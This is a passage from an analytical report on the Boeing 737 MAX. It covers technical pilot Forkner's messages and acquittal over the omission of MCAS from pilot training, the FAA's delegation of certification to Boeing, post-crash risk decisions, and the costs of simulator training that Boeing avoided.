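Forkner and his colleagues knew how much Level B mattered to the company. In November 2014 another technical pilot told him in a chat message that "nothing can jepordize level b". The following month Forkner wrote that if Boeing lost Level B, people would blame him personally for costing it "tens of millions of dollars". In August 2016 the Aircraft Evaluation Group provisionally approved Level B. Forkner told colleagues that the programme's managers were "VERY happy" and noted that the approval assumed "no significant systems changes to the airplane".

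On 10 November 2016 Forkner wrote about a possible change to a different part of the flight controls. He reminded colleagues that the programme had directed them "to not create any differences" between the MAX and the older 737. He warned that going back to the regulators to report one would be "a huge threat" to the training decision. The Department of Justice includes this email in the facts that Boeing accepted. The email does not concern MCAS, but it shows that Forkner understood the risk of reporting a new difference.

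Five days later, while flying the MAX in a simulator, Forkner found MCAS operating at low speed. He told the other technical pilot in a chat that day that it was active down to Mach 0.2 and "running rampant in the sim". His colleague replied that they would have to update a description of Speed Trim. Forkner wrote, "so I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". His colleague answered that it had not been a lie, because "no one told us that was the case".

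The two men were writing privately and had little reason to deceive each other, so their messages are good evidence that Boeing's engineers still had not told them about the redesign more than seven months after the programme's leaders approved it. This supports an innocent explanation for Forkner's request in March. But the messages also show that by the evening of 15 November both men knew the FAA group had an outdated description of MCAS.

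According to the Department of Justice, Forkner asked a senior engineer about the change around this time, and the engineer confirmed that MCAS was no longer limited to high-speed wind-up turns. Forkner did not mention what he had found when an employee of the Aircraft Evaluation Group asked about his simulator session. On 17 November the group sent Boeing its draft report on pilot training. Boeing returned it five days later with Forkner's proposal to delete a reference to MCAS. He wrote that "we agreed" to leave MCAS out because it was outside the normal operating envelope.

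Forkner repeated the request on 17 January 2017, in an email about the tables that list the differences between the two generations of the 737. He told the FAA to delete MCAS and reminded it that "we decided we weren't going to cover it". The Department of Justice's *Criminal Information* (2021), which charged Boeing with conspiracy, lists this email among the acts that furthered the scheme. The FAA published its report in July 2017. The report specified Level B training and did not mention MCAS. Forkner sent copies to airlines two days later.

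These two requests are the strongest evidence of concealment. The FAA group had agreed to leave out a system that worked only in high-speed turns, and Forkner relied on that agreement after learning that the system was no longer limited to them. Because he had found this out for himself by then, the argument that nobody had told him was much weaker.

There are still innocent explanations. In his first message about the low-speed activation, Forkner wrote that this was what a simulator engineer "thinks is happening", so he may not have been sure whether he had seen a feature of the aircraft or a fault in the simulator. He may also have thought that flying close to a stall still counted as outside normal operation. The senior engineer's confirmation makes the first explanation harder to accept, but it doesn't rule out the second.

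### What the jury decided

In October 2021 a grand jury in Texas indicted Forkner on two counts of fraud involving aircraft parts and four of wire fraud (fraud that uses electronic communication between states). The aircraft-parts counts were dismissed in February 2022, according to FlightGlobal's *Former Boeing pilot found not guilty of defrauding US government*, so only the wire fraud counts went to trial.

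Each of those counts concerned one invoice that Boeing had sent to one of two airlines in northern Texas between August 2017 and June 2018. The Department of Justice alleged that Forkner had knowingly, and with intent to defraud, devised a scheme to obtain money through false statements. It said that he deceived the FAA about MCAS, and that the airlines then bought the aircraft without information that mattered to the price. The jury did not have to decide the broader questions debated in public, such as whether Boeing should have told pilots about MCAS or whether others at the company were to blame for not doing so.

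Forkner's lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the software changes, according to AVweb's *Pilot Acquitted In MAX Case*. The Daily Herald's *Former Boeing test pilot found not guilty of deceiving FAA* reports that they also called him a scapegoat for Boeing and FAA officials who wanted to avoid blame after the crashes. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram reports that testimony took less than three days. Forkner did not testify, and the only defence witness, a current Boeing pilot, testified for about an hour.

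The jury acquitted him on 23 March 2022 after less than two hours. The Department of Justice later added the verdict to its press release announcing the charges, *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud*.

Jurors must acquit if they have a reasonable doubt about guilt, so Aviation Week's *Former 737 MAX Chief Pilot Did Not Deceive FAA, Jury Finds* overstates Forkner's acquittal when it reports that the jury determined he did not intentionally deceive the agency. The magazine Flying more carefully describes the verdict as a finding of insufficient evidence that he meant to deceive. It also reports that one juror saw the case as more of a "corporate and regulatory failure of communication". That was one person's view, but it fits the messages in which the two pilots complained that nobody had told them about the change.

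The verdict is hard to reconcile with what Boeing had already admitted. In the January 2021 agreement that deferred its prosecution, the company accepted that it had "intentionally withheld and concealed" information from the Aircraft Evaluation Group through two of its technical pilots. It also accepted that the agreed facts proved the charge beyond a reasonable doubt. But Forkner was not a party to the agreement, and a company settling its own case has good reason to accept an account that places the misconduct with two employees. The jury's verdict deserves more weight on what Forkner intended, because his lawyers could contest the evidence.

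Forkner was acquitted, but his emails still show that he asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of its report. The FAA group that wrote the report did not know that Boeing had expanded the system, and the pilots did not get that information either. According to Flying, Forkner was the only Boeing employee to face criminal charges over the MAX, so no jury has examined anyone else's part in what happened.

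### The alert that did not work

Boeing also kept quiet about the software mistake that disabled the "AOA DISAGREE" alert on most of the MAX fleet, although it learned of the mistake soon after the aircraft entered service. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure criticises the company's "lack of transparency" about the alert.

The motive that Boeing's employees described in 2013 hardly applies to the alert. Boeing had not planned to disable the alert, which was already part of the certified design, and telling airlines that it did not work would probably not have required simulator training. More likely, Boeing's staff had decided the fault was unimportant and saw no need to report it to people who might disagree.

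Boeing may have kept quiet about MCAS partly for the same reason. Engineers who thought a false activation would look like an ordinary runaway stabilizer could sincerely believe that pilots gained nothing from knowing its cause. Boeing also had a commercial motive, which its own employees wrote down, but the employees who left MCAS out may not have thought they were hiding anything dangerous. With both the alert and MCAS, Boeing decided for itself what pilots and mechanics needed to know, and they could not challenge its decision because they did not know there was anything to ask about.

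### Boeing's explanation

Boeing's main defence is that its employees "repeatedly disclosed the existence of MCAS" to the FAA, foreign regulators and customers over many years. Boeing made this argument in a September 2020 letter to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, adding that the employees had used the system's name and expressly called it new. It also told the committee that it had informed regulators several times that MCAS had been expanded to work at low speeds, and that FAA staff had seen the expanded version during certification flights.

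The committee accepts much of this, including that some of the information Boeing gave the FAA described MCAS as new. The Department of Justice found that Boeing's staff had told the FAA's certification personnel about the wider speed range. This evidence shows that Boeing did not keep the whole system secret from the FAA. It also suggests that Boeing did not follow the 2013 plan consistently, since some employees called MCAS new when the plan was to present it as an addition to Speed Trim.

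But these disclosures do not address the complaint that pilots were not told. Boeing told certification engineers about the change, but a separate group, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, set pilot training. Boeing also told an airline's managers that MCAS existed, but the system was still not in their pilots' manuals. Boeing's defence would be stronger if it had told the Aircraft Evaluation Group about the redesign before the group decided on Level B.

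The employees who met in 2013 recorded that they preferred to describe MCAS as part of the Speed Trim System because of the effect on certification and training. Boeing could also say that this description was correct, because the software is technically part of that system. Dennis Muilenburg, then the chief executive, was still calling it an extension of Speed Trim in written answers to the committee after the hearing in October 2019. But people can choose an accurate description because it will mislead, so the employees' reason would matter even if every engineer agreed with the classification.

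The description may also have made MCAS harder for pilots to recognise. Indonesian investigators thought that a crew who did not know about MCAS might mistake it for Speed Trim, as the captain of Lion Air flight 043 did. Telling pilots only that MCAS was a revision of Speed Trim might not have helped them much, because they needed to know how the two differed.

At the October 2019 hearing, Muilenburg gave a different reason for leaving MCAS out of the training documents. He said Boeing had wanted to give pilots what they needed to fly the aircraft "rather than try to educate them on the system details", and to avoid adding "more information than what is useful for the pilots".

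This argument has a sound basis, because an airliner contains far more software than any pilot could learn, and irrelevant detail can make a manual harder to use in an emergency. The committee replied that Muilenburg's explanation did not match the 2013 meeting notes, which were about certification, training and cost. That objection is fair, but a company can believe that a detail is useless to pilots and also be glad to save money by omitting it.

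The better objection is that the principle did not justify leaving out MCAS. A useful test is whether a pilot who knew about a system would do anything differently. MCAS stopped when the crew extended the flaps, and it started again after each use of the trim switch. Knowing either fact could change what a pilot did in the next minute, so both were the kind of information Muilenburg thought belonged in a manual.

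### The letter of January 2019

Boeing continued to defend the omission after the first crash. In December 2018, after Boeing had told airlines about MCAS, the head of the FAA board that set training for the 737 wrote to the company. Boeing replied on 30 January 2019, three months after the loss of Lion Air flight 610, that its rationale for removing MCAS from the training material "remains valid". It wrote that the differences MCAS made to the aircraft did not affect "pilot knowledge, skills, abilities, or flight safety".

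The sender was the deputy head of the Boeing organisation that does certification work for the FAA. The message was therefore a formal position from a part of the company with a duty to the regulator, and is much stronger evidence of Boeing's official view than a chat between two pilots. Forkner had left Boeing for Southwest Airlines in July 2018. Whatever he intended in 2016 and 2017, others at Boeing later adopted the same argument, so it is difficult to treat the omission as one man's scheme.

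The letter is harder to use as evidence of motive because it is consistent with both sincere belief and self-protection. Boeing's staff may have believed what Forkner had told the FAA, since they stuck to it when secrecy was no longer possible. But changing position would also have meant conceding that Boeing's training had been inadequate, and might have put Level B at risk. The letter does show that a fatal crash and the criticism that followed had not changed the company's stated view of what pilots needed.

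Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed less than six weeks later. At the October hearing, Hamilton told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that "since these accidents, we understand that pilots do want more information", and that Boeing would add it to the operations and training manuals. This reversed Boeing's policy but was only a partial admission. Hamilton attributed the change to what Boeing had learned about pilots' wishes, whereas the January letter had denied that MCAS affected what they needed to know. He did not say that cost had influenced the original decision.

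### How far up the decision went

Senior managers created the pressure to keep training at Level B. Teal listed the training level as a risk, Forkner described a programme directive against creating differences, and the managers welcomed the FAA's provisional decision. Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, also approved the redesign of MCAS. But none of the messages described here shows a senior manager ordering anyone to conceal the system from pilots or to keep the redesign from the Aircraft Evaluation Group.

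The Department of Justice went further, stating that the misconduct was not "facilitated by senior management", was not widespread and did not involve many employees. It cited these as reasons not to appoint an independent monitor to supervise Boeing. This finding deserves caution because it comes from a negotiated settlement and prosecutors did not have to defend it in court. In calculating the fine, the department also assumed that someone with "substantial authority" at Boeing had taken part in the offence, condoned it or deliberately ignored it. "Substantial authority" is a legal category that is not limited to top executives.

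The committee's staff wrote that it was "difficult to know" whether Boeing was being deliberately deceptive or showing poor judgement when it removed MCAS from the manuals and said nothing about the 2012 simulator result. This is more cautious than much of their report, and it is the right conclusion from the documents they quote.

Forkner may not have needed an order, because he expected people to blame him if Boeing lost Level B and believed that reporting a new difference would threaten it. An employee in that position can work out what his managers would prefer without asking them. His emails are better evidence of this pressure than of any instruction, though they describe only how he saw his job.

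The commercial motive does less to explain why Boeing's engineers did not tell the company's own technical pilots about the redesign. The engineers who changed MCAS discussed its new speed range with the FAA's certification staff, so they were not keeping it secret. Someone may have withheld the information from Forkner's team to protect the training decision, but poor communication between departments would explain the two pilots' surprise in November 2016 at least as well. To decide between these explanations, investigators would need to know which engineers were responsible for informing the technical pilots, and why they had not done so by the time Forkner flew the simulator.

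## What reviews of the certification show about delegated oversight

Boeing told some of the FAA's certification staff that MCAS now worked at low speeds. The agency's test pilots knew, but the engineer who reviewed the system's safety assessment did not. By the time the FAA certified the MAX, it had delegated final approval of MCAS to Boeing.

Several official reviews have traced how this happened. The most technical is the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). Christopher Hart, a former NTSB chairman, led a panel of 28 members from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. None of the FAA members had helped certify the MAX. The panel spent two weeks reviewing Boeing's compliance records, but export controls and accident-investigation rules kept it from seeing some information.

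The Department of Transportation's inspector general, who audits the FAA, covered much of the same material in two reports. The first (DOT Office of Inspector General, 2020) is a timeline without recommendations. The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS* describes it in detail, based on the Seattle Times's copy. The second, an audit with recommendations, followed in February 2021.

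### How MCAS passed through certification

A certification plan sets out how a manufacturer will show that part of an aircraft meets the rules. The FAA can approve the evidence itself or delegate that work to the manufacturer's authorized representatives. On the MAX, it delegated more of the work as the project went on, according to the inspector general's figures in The Columbian.

| Date | Plans delegated to Boeing | Share |
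|---|---|---|
| Late 2013 | 28 of 87 | 32 percent |
| Late 2016 | 79 of 91 | 87 percent |
| March 2017 | 91 of 91 | 100 percent |

The joint review put the initial share at about 40 percent, perhaps because its team counted differently. The team also thought that few other manufacturers had this much authority over their own plans, though it had not examined them all.

MCAS went through the process in six steps:

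1. In early meetings Boeing presented MCAS to the FAA briefly and as a change to Speed Trim, the description its employees had agreed on in June 2013 with an authorized representative's approval. Boeing also indicated that MCAS would seldom activate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020). The FAA therefore did not review it in detail. Its attention went to the engines, spoilers and landing gear, as AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) recounts.
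2. The FAA nevertheless kept the approval of safety documents related to MCAS for itself at first.
3. FAA staff raised the concern that many small differences from the 737 NG might together require more than Level B training. Boeing answered that no earlier project had set such a precedent and that the FAA's guidance did not require anyone to add the differences up. The FAA accepted this on 26 January 2016.
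4. In March 2016 Boeing made MCAS stronger and extended it to low speeds. It did not send the FAA documents detailing the change, but the FAA pilots who flew the aircraft in the last months of certification learned of it.
5. An FAA engineer reviewed the safety assessment and recommended that the agency delegate approval to Boeing. He later told the inspector general that he had not known about the increase in power.
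6. By March 2017 Boeing had authority over every plan, and the FAA certified the aircraft.

The FAA lacked information about MCAS before it delegated most of the work, which helps explain why it did so. When it delegated the approval, it lost its last regular chance to learn that the description of MCAS was out of date.

### What the documents left out

The joint review found that the FAA "was not completely unaware of MCAS". But Boeing had given separate groups fragments of information about it, and technical staff could not have learned from the documents submitted for approval how MCAS was built, which sensors it used or how far it could move the stabilizer. This was partly because the MAX was approved under an amended certificate. Many of its documents were revisions of those for the 737 NG, and Boeing's engineers had spread the description of MCAS across several of them.

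| Document | Purpose | What reached the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| Certification plans | Set out how Boeing would show compliance | Plans that Boeing had not updated for low-speed MCAS |
| Functional hazard assessment | Rates the severity of each failure | A summary without the detailed assumptions |
| System safety assessment | Shows that the design is reliable enough for those ratings | A version that covered only high-speed MCAS |
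| Single and multiple failure analysis | Follows the effects of failures across the whole aircraft | Nothing, because Boeing treated it as internal |

The FAA received the hazard and early safety assessments only when it was ready to authorize its own flight tests. By then, according to the joint review, the agency could no longer influence the design. The Columbian reported that Boeing also never submitted its 2016 revision of the hazard assessment, which repeated the warning that a slow pilot reaction could be catastrophic.

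Revision C of Boeing's requirements for the MCAS software contained only high-speed values, like the version on the military tanker. Revision D added the low-speed values, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The joint review found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the MCAS software after Revision C. Boeing had reasoned that high speed was the critical case and that adding low speeds therefore did not require a new assessment.

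Relying on the high-speed assessment would have been reasonable if only the speed range had changed. A given stabilizer movement has more effect at high speed, so that assessment could also cover low speed. But Boeing had also increased the stabilizer movement and dropped the load-factor condition, and a new assessment should have started from those two changes.

### How the calculations missed a single bad vane

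When Boeing analyzed combined failures, it considered only the worst case for the angle-of-attack vanes, in which one stops working and the other sends false readings. It rated this case catastrophic. The Columbian, apparently describing the same analysis, reports that Boeing accepted the risk because it was extremely remote.

Suppose an angle-of-attack vane fails once in 100,000 flight hours. If failures are independent, both vanes will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. A single vane failure is at least 100,000 times as likely, and on the MAX one vane's false reading was enough to activate MCAS. Engineers often study the worst case and assume it covers lesser failures, but here the lesser failure had become nearly as dangerous and was far more common.

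Boeing also used a calculation that reduced how reliable MCAS had to be. It had rated one kind of false activation as hazardous, so its probability could be no more than one in 10 million. Boeing multiplied the probability of the failure by one in 1,000, its figure for how often the aircraft would be flying in the relevant conditions, which allowed the failure itself to be as likely as one in 10,000. The joint review objected that the one in 1,000 figure came from guidance on choosing flight tests, and that using it was not a standard way to show that a system is safe.

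The shortcut also depended on Boeing's less severe rating for the same failure in normal flight. A false activation in an ordinary climb could destroy an aircraft, as it did twice, so there was no reason to reduce the estimated risk by a factor of 1,000.

A test of how the MAX handled when out of trim was similarly mild. The rules base this test on three seconds of trim movement, and Boeing used the normal electric trim rate of 0.2 degrees a second, which gives 0.6 degrees. The MCAS rate of 0.27 degrees a second would have given 0.81 degrees, and a full low-speed MCAS movement was 2.5 degrees.

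The way variants are certified made these gaps easier to miss. The angle-of-attack vanes were the same as on the 737 NG, and MCAS did not affect them, so they counted as neither changed nor affected under the Changed Product Rule. But their readings now controlled a system that could move the stabilizer. The joint review recommended that regulators also examine unchanged parts that can affect a change, which would have brought the vanes into the assessment.

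### Who knew about the 2016 change

The inspector general found poor communication within the FAA and between the agency and Boeing. Even so, Boeing was responsible for putting the 2016 change into the documents the safety engineers relied on, and an informal explanation to a test pilot could not replace those documents.

The Columbian describes Boeing's conduct as "a deliberate veiling of the details that comes close to deception". The inspector general, in the passage the newspaper quotes, says more mildly that the 2013 meeting was an example of how Boeing presented MCAS to regulators "in order to meet program goals". Steven Bradbury, then the department's general counsel, wrote in a memo attached to the timeline that certification depends on "complete, candid information from manufacturers". He blamed the FAA's incomplete understanding on a lack of effective communication, but the FAA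 is part of his department, which had an interest in defending it.

The FAA board that set pilot training was in a worse position than the safety engineers. According to the joint review, the board could not have known the full effect of the new design from the information it had received, and would not have realised that any was missing.

Federal regulations require the FAA to approve an airplane flight manual containing all normal and emergency procedures, but the FAA's guidance let Boeing put most procedures in the flight crew operations manual, which the agency does not approve. The joint review found that Boeing could therefore change procedures without certification oversight. It also found that no formal process ensured that specialists in certification, operations and human factors agreed before Boeing removed MCAS from the draft.

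### What foreign regulators saw

During its own review of the MAX, the European regulator, EASA, recommended that Boeing submit the single and multiple failure analysis as part of the certification, according to the joint review. Boeing kept the document internal. EASA's recommendation concerned how Boeing demonstrated the safety of the whole aircraft, so it does not show that EASA had identified a danger in MCAS. But a regulator with that analysis could have seen that Boeing had not separately studied a false reading from a single angle-of-attack vane.

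In a letter to the inspector general, DeFazio and Larsen, who led the House investigation, pointed out that Boeing's 2013 plan for describing MCAS also covered how the company would present it to EASA. A second regulator is a weaker safeguard if the manufacturer gives it the same selective description as the first.

The joint review pointed out that after an accident, foreign regulators also rely on the country that certified the aircraft's design to judge the risk and act on their behalf, while the rules of the investigation restrict what that country may tell them. This mattered for the MAX because both crashes happened outside the United States.

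Boeing's assumptions about pilots also fitted some countries better than others. It had argued for exceptions from current rules partly because MAX pilots would be experienced on the 737 NG and might find differences confusing. The joint review considered the assumption about experience unwarranted. Air Canada bought the MAX as its first 737, and the first officer of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 had gone straight to the MAX as a new pilot. American airlines also require more flying hours before hiring a pilot than airlines in many other countries do.

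### Regulatory capture or missing information

Staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed "grossly insufficient oversight" on regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Their evidence includes Boeing's failure to tell the regulator that a Boeing test pilot had reacted slowly in 2012 and that Boeing engineers had questioned relying on one vane. These omissions are serious, but they show that the regulator lacked information rather than that it was captured, since even an agency hostile to Boeing could not have acted on a test result it never received.

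Evidence of capture would have to show the FAA deferring to Boeing on matters it did know about. The January 2016 exchange is a better example. FAA staff had recognised that many small changes could add up, but the agency accepted an answer based on precedent and the wording of its guidance. It had also accepted that modern crew alerts would be impractical for the 737 because of their cost. Both decisions look deferential, although they followed the agency's rules and did not directly concern MCAS.

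The Secretary of Transportation's special committee was much less critical. AVweb's *Committee Finds Proper Process Followed In MAX Certification* reports that the committee found the FAA's procedures effective overall but in need of reform, including closer coordination among the agency's offices. Grams luftfartsblogg's *737 MAX Special Committee Report Seeks FAA* (2020) adds that the committee noted the FAA had kept design approval for MCAS before delegating the certification work. This is a weak defence of the FAA, because the engineer who recommended the delegation did not know how MCAS had changed.

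Two senior Republicans on the House committee, Sam Graves and Garret Graves, also said that the FAA had followed its process and that some of the assumptions behind its decisions needed re-examining (Air Freight News, *Ranking members Graves & Graves statement*, 2020). The Democratic staff accepted that Boeing and the FAA might have complied with the rules, but thought two crashes of a compliant aircraft proved the system "fundamentally flawed". The two sides agreed on what had happened but not on how much of the system to change.

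Senate Republicans were harsher. Roger Wicker, who chaired the Commerce Committee, ordered an investigation after whistleblowers approached its staff in April 2019. The staff concluded that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reaction times while the agency was reviewing the repaired MAX. They also reported that senior FAA leaders might have obstructed the inspector general's work. The investigation relied heavily on whistleblowers, but its finding about the simulator tests comes closer to showing regulatory capture than most of the evidence from the original certification, because by then the FAA knew that pilots' reactions to MCAS were in question.

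A 2021 audit by the DOT Office of Inspector General found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the process had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The FAA's guidance did not deal adequately with new technology in existing models, and the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments until after the first crash. The audit gives the most convincing account of the original certification because it explains how the FAA could follow its procedures and still certify a system it misunderstood.

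### Expertise and independence

According to the joint review, which accepted the usual case for delegation, even extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays involved. But the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had only 24 engineers, six of them senior, and about two technical staff for each of Boeing's aircraft programmes. Some had little certification experience, and the staff could not have repeated Boeing's analyses.

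But the regulator benefits from the manufacturer's expertise only if the people who have it can speak freely. At Boeing, an authorized representative with a technical concern had to try to resolve it inside the company before involving the FAA's specialists. Representatives could contact the agency directly to understand an approved method of showing compliance, but they had to send Boeing's certification organisation a summary of the conversation. According to the joint review, these layers might keep concerns from reaching the regulator. The review also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on its representatives. Many of them had reported such pressure in a survey that the inspector general described in 2015.

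A separate Senate Commerce Committee document reports whistleblowers' claims that managers did not listen to engineers with specialist knowledge during the certification of the MAX and the 787. These allegations fit the emails in which Boeing's engineers asked about a single vane and then dropped the matter. Delegated oversight benefits from a company's expertise only if its managers let that expertise affect the design.

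Boeing's organisation also left few people free to challenge an assessment. Each system team did both the design and the safety analysis, and the joint review team could not establish whether an independent safety group coordinated the work. The review team thought Boeing used hazard assessments to document designs it had already chosen, when they should have influenced the choice. For MCAS, Boeing documented the existing design and concluded that pilot training and procedures made it safe enough. Boeing's own instructions were to try to remove a hazard, design protection against it or provide a warning before relying on the pilot.

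These weaknesses would have mattered even if Boeing had not wanted to avoid simulator training. An engineer who both designs a system and rates its failures has reasons to see the rating as settled, and an authorized representative who works for the same company may share its assumptions. The inspector general concluded in an audit that Boeing's arrangements did not make its representatives independent enough.

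### The risk estimate after the first crash

After Lion Air flight 610 crashed, the FAA had to decide whether airlines could keep flying the MAX while Boeing changed the software. To make such decisions, the agency estimates the fleet's accident risk until a permanent fix is in place and compares it with a guideline. If the estimate is within the guideline, aircraft can usually keep flying with an interim measure. The House committee's staff examined the MAX calculation under the heading "Gambling with the Public's Safety".

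The interim measure was the November 2018 directive, which told pilots to use the runaway-stabilizer procedure. Boeing was working under FAA supervision to redesign the software by 12 April 2019 (Insurance Journal, 2020). Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed 33 days before that date.

A risk estimate can help regulators weigh a fault against the costs of grounding aircraft and treat different faults consistently. But the joint review objected to using the ordinary guideline after a fatal crash. Most faults the FAA assesses this way are found through routine reports or by engineers, before anyone has died. The review suggested that after a fatal accident the acceptable risk might fall to between 10 and 25 percent of the normal level.

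If the risk builds up at a constant rate, that change would shorten the permitted delay by the same proportion. A fault that could normally remain for ten months would need a fix within one to two and a half months. Boeing's target for fixing the MAX was about five and a half months after the first crash.

Any estimate of the risk during that period also depends on how reliably crews will follow the interim procedure. The joint review described an earlier case that should have made the FAA cautious. In 2005 a Helios Airways 737 lost cabin pressure and crashed, and the FAA later ordered crews to put on oxygen masks whenever the altitude warning horn sounded. An FAA inspector was later in the cockpit of a major US airline's 737 when the horn sounded, and the pilots did not put on their masks. The FAA eventually required crews to discuss the procedure before the first flight of the day.

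The panel recommended considering similar briefings after other fatal accidents. The November directive did not require a briefing, which would have reminded MAX pilots of the cutout switches and perhaps of the need to trim first.

### Whether direct review would have caught the flaw

According to the joint review, more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. The specialists who wrote it knew how the aircraft had crashed, so hindsight may have influenced their judgement. Their conclusion seems reasonable for the reliance on a single vane, but the FAA might not have noticed all the other problems.

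An FAA engineer with a full description of MCAS would have seen a powerful new function that depended on one sensor. The engineer could also have objected that FAA guidance does not allow a single failure to trigger a system that identifies a stall by pushing the nose down. Boeing did not classify MCAS as such a system, but the joint review could not rule out that it worked as one. If the FAA had reviewed MCAS directly, it would have had to decide this question for itself, and it would probably also have asked for an analysis of Boeing's unusual use of the stabilizer.

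The assumption about pilots would have been harder to catch, because Boeing had taken it from FAA guidance. The FAA's own studies had found that private pilots could take many seconds, sometimes minutes, to recognise and respond to a malfunction. A NASA study found that airline pilots were also much slower than the guidance assumed, even when they expected the event. The FAA had not updated its guidance to reflect these findings. It also had very few human factors specialists, and nobody had flagged MCAS for their attention.

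FAA test pilots learned about the stronger version of MCAS before certification, but this did not lead to a new safety assessment. They may have seen nothing alarming, since MCAS would mostly have done what Boeing intended on a flight with working vanes. In January 2019, after the first crash, the FAA's engineers began their own detailed analysis. Some told the inspector general that this was the first time they had seen in full how MCAS worked. *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight* (Gates, 2021) reports that their review was still with managers when the second aircraft crashed.

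If the FAA had reviewed MCAS directly using only the documents Boeing submitted, it would probably have missed the flaw. With the documents Boeing omitted, it would have had a good chance of finding that MCAS depended on one angle-of-attack vane. That alone might have been enough, because if the FAA had then made Boeing compare the two vanes, the software could have ignored the false reading no matter how slowly the pilots reacted.

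### Delegation since the crashes

In November 2019 the FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft. It said it would keep this authority until Boeing had "fully functional quality control and verification processes", according to AIN (2019). This tightened control over production, but it would not have caught the problem with MCAS, because an airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. The aircraft that crashed were built with the version of MCAS that the FAA had certified.

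Boeing's production later became a serious problem too. In October 2024, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) found those processes ineffective. AIN's *DOT IG* (2024) reports that the FAA did not use data to decide which parts of Boeing's production to audit, and did not design its audits to give a comprehensive assessment. The agency had taken back work from Boeing without developing a reliable way to find the company's most serious problems.

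The FAA began to return the authority to Boeing in September 2025. AVweb's *FAA Lets Boeing Certify 737 MAX, 787 Again* reports that Boeing and the FAA would issue certificates in alternate weeks, while FAA inspectors spent more time watching production. The alternating schedule lets the FAA compare Boeing's decisions with its own. That same month, the agency proposed to fine Boeing $3.1 million, partly for interfering with the independence of safety officials. The interference allegation concerns the same weakness that the joint review found six years earlier.

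A 2020 law now requires manufacturers to disclose more to the FAA about the kind of design work that allowed MCAS through. The inspector general's 2021 audit made 14 recommendations, and the FAA agreed with all of them. Two were still open in June 2026. One was to update the Changed Product Rule for new technology. The other was to establish written procedures and a formal record of approvals for the Aircraft Evaluation Group, the office that had agreed by email to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

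## What the omission saved Boeing and what the crashes cost it

Boeing probably saved a few hundred million dollars at most by keeping simulator training out of the MAX programme, though the amount depends on what the FAA would have required if it had known more about MCAS. Boeing later estimated its expenses from the crashes and the grounding at more than $20 billion. By those totals, leaving MCAS out of the manuals was a terrible bargain, although nobody at Boeing knew in advance how large the expenses would be.

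### What simulator training would have cost an airline

The sessions themselves would not have been very expensive. In June 2017 Forkner told an airline that Boeing did not understand what its pilots would gain from a three-hour simulator session, according to an email quoted by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Southwest, which had nearly 10,000 pilots and three MAX simulators in January 2020, makes a useful example. Assume that:

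- each three-hour session trains two pilots
- each simulator runs 20 hours a day and does no other work
- a session costs the airline $3,000 a pilot, including the instructor, travel and the pilot's pay.

The three simulators could then train 40 pilots a day, so Southwest would need 250 days and $30 million to train everyone. American Airlines, with 4,200 pilots and one simulator, would need 315 days and about $13 million. The price per pilot is a guess, but even at double that price, Southwest would pay only $60 million. The delay would be harder to avoid, because airlines also need simulators for regular training and checks. If Southwest could spare only a third of its simulator hours for this training, it would need about two years.

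During that time, only crews in which both pilots had completed the training could fly both generations of the 737. If the airline paired its pilots at random, the share of such crews would be the square of the share of pilots it had trained.

| Pilots with the training | Crews that can fly either aircraft |
|---|---|
| 25 percent | 6 percent |
| 50 percent | 25 percent |
| 75 percent | 56 percent |
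| 90 percent | 81 percent |

When half of Southwest's pilots had been trained, three in four randomly paired crews included an untrained pilot and could not take over a MAX at short notice. Southwest could pair trained pilots with each other, but it would then have to manage two groups of pilots and keep standby crews for both. With a single pool, it could replace a sick pilot or a broken aircraft with the nearest one available.

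Forkner made a similar point in February 2015 to Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, and Michael Teal, its chief engineer. He wrote that a training requirement above Level B would be "unrecoverable" for early customers that flew both generations of the 737. He cited the shortage of simulators, not the price of using them.

Southwest had already taken steps to protect its common pool of pilots. Its pilots claimed that their contract limited how many types of 737 they had to fly, and that they did not have to fly the MAX. The airline disagreed, but it retired its oldest 737s faster partly because of the dispute, according to Leeham News (2016). A new contract settled the dispute about a year before Southwest's first MAX flight.

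### The clause in Southwest's contract

In December 2011 Southwest became the first airline to complete an order for the MAX. It ordered 150, along with 58 737 NGs, in a deal that Aerospace Manufacturing and Design valued at nearly $19 billion at list prices. Southwest later described two promises in the contract in a letter to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure:

- Boeing would pay $1 million for each MAX it delivered if Southwest's pilots could not fly the two generations interchangeably "due to any reason".
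- If the FAA required more than 10 hours of training or any simulator training, Boeing would reimburse Southwest's direct training costs beyond 10 hours.

The committee's staff assumed that a simulator requirement would trigger the $1 million payment, and concluded that Boeing would have owed Southwest nearly $400 million. The contract terms they describe don't fully support that conclusion. A pilot who had completed a simulator session could fly both aircraft, so the requirement would not in itself have permanently stopped pilots from being interchangeable. Southwest might have claimed the money during a long training backlog, but the outcome would have depended on the contract's exact wording.

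The committee's total also seems to include aircraft that Southwest had only an option to buy. The table shows what Boeing would have owed for different numbers of aircraft if the clause had applied.

| Aircraft counted | Number | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Southwest's original order in 2011 | 150 | $150 million |
| Delivered or on firm order in October 2019 | 280 | $280 million |
| The same, plus options | 395 | $395 million |

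When Boeing signed the contract, $150 million was less than 1 percent of the deal's list price but at least five times the estimated cost of putting every Southwest pilot through a simulator session. The two companies evidently thought a common pilot pool was worth much more than the cost of the training it avoided.

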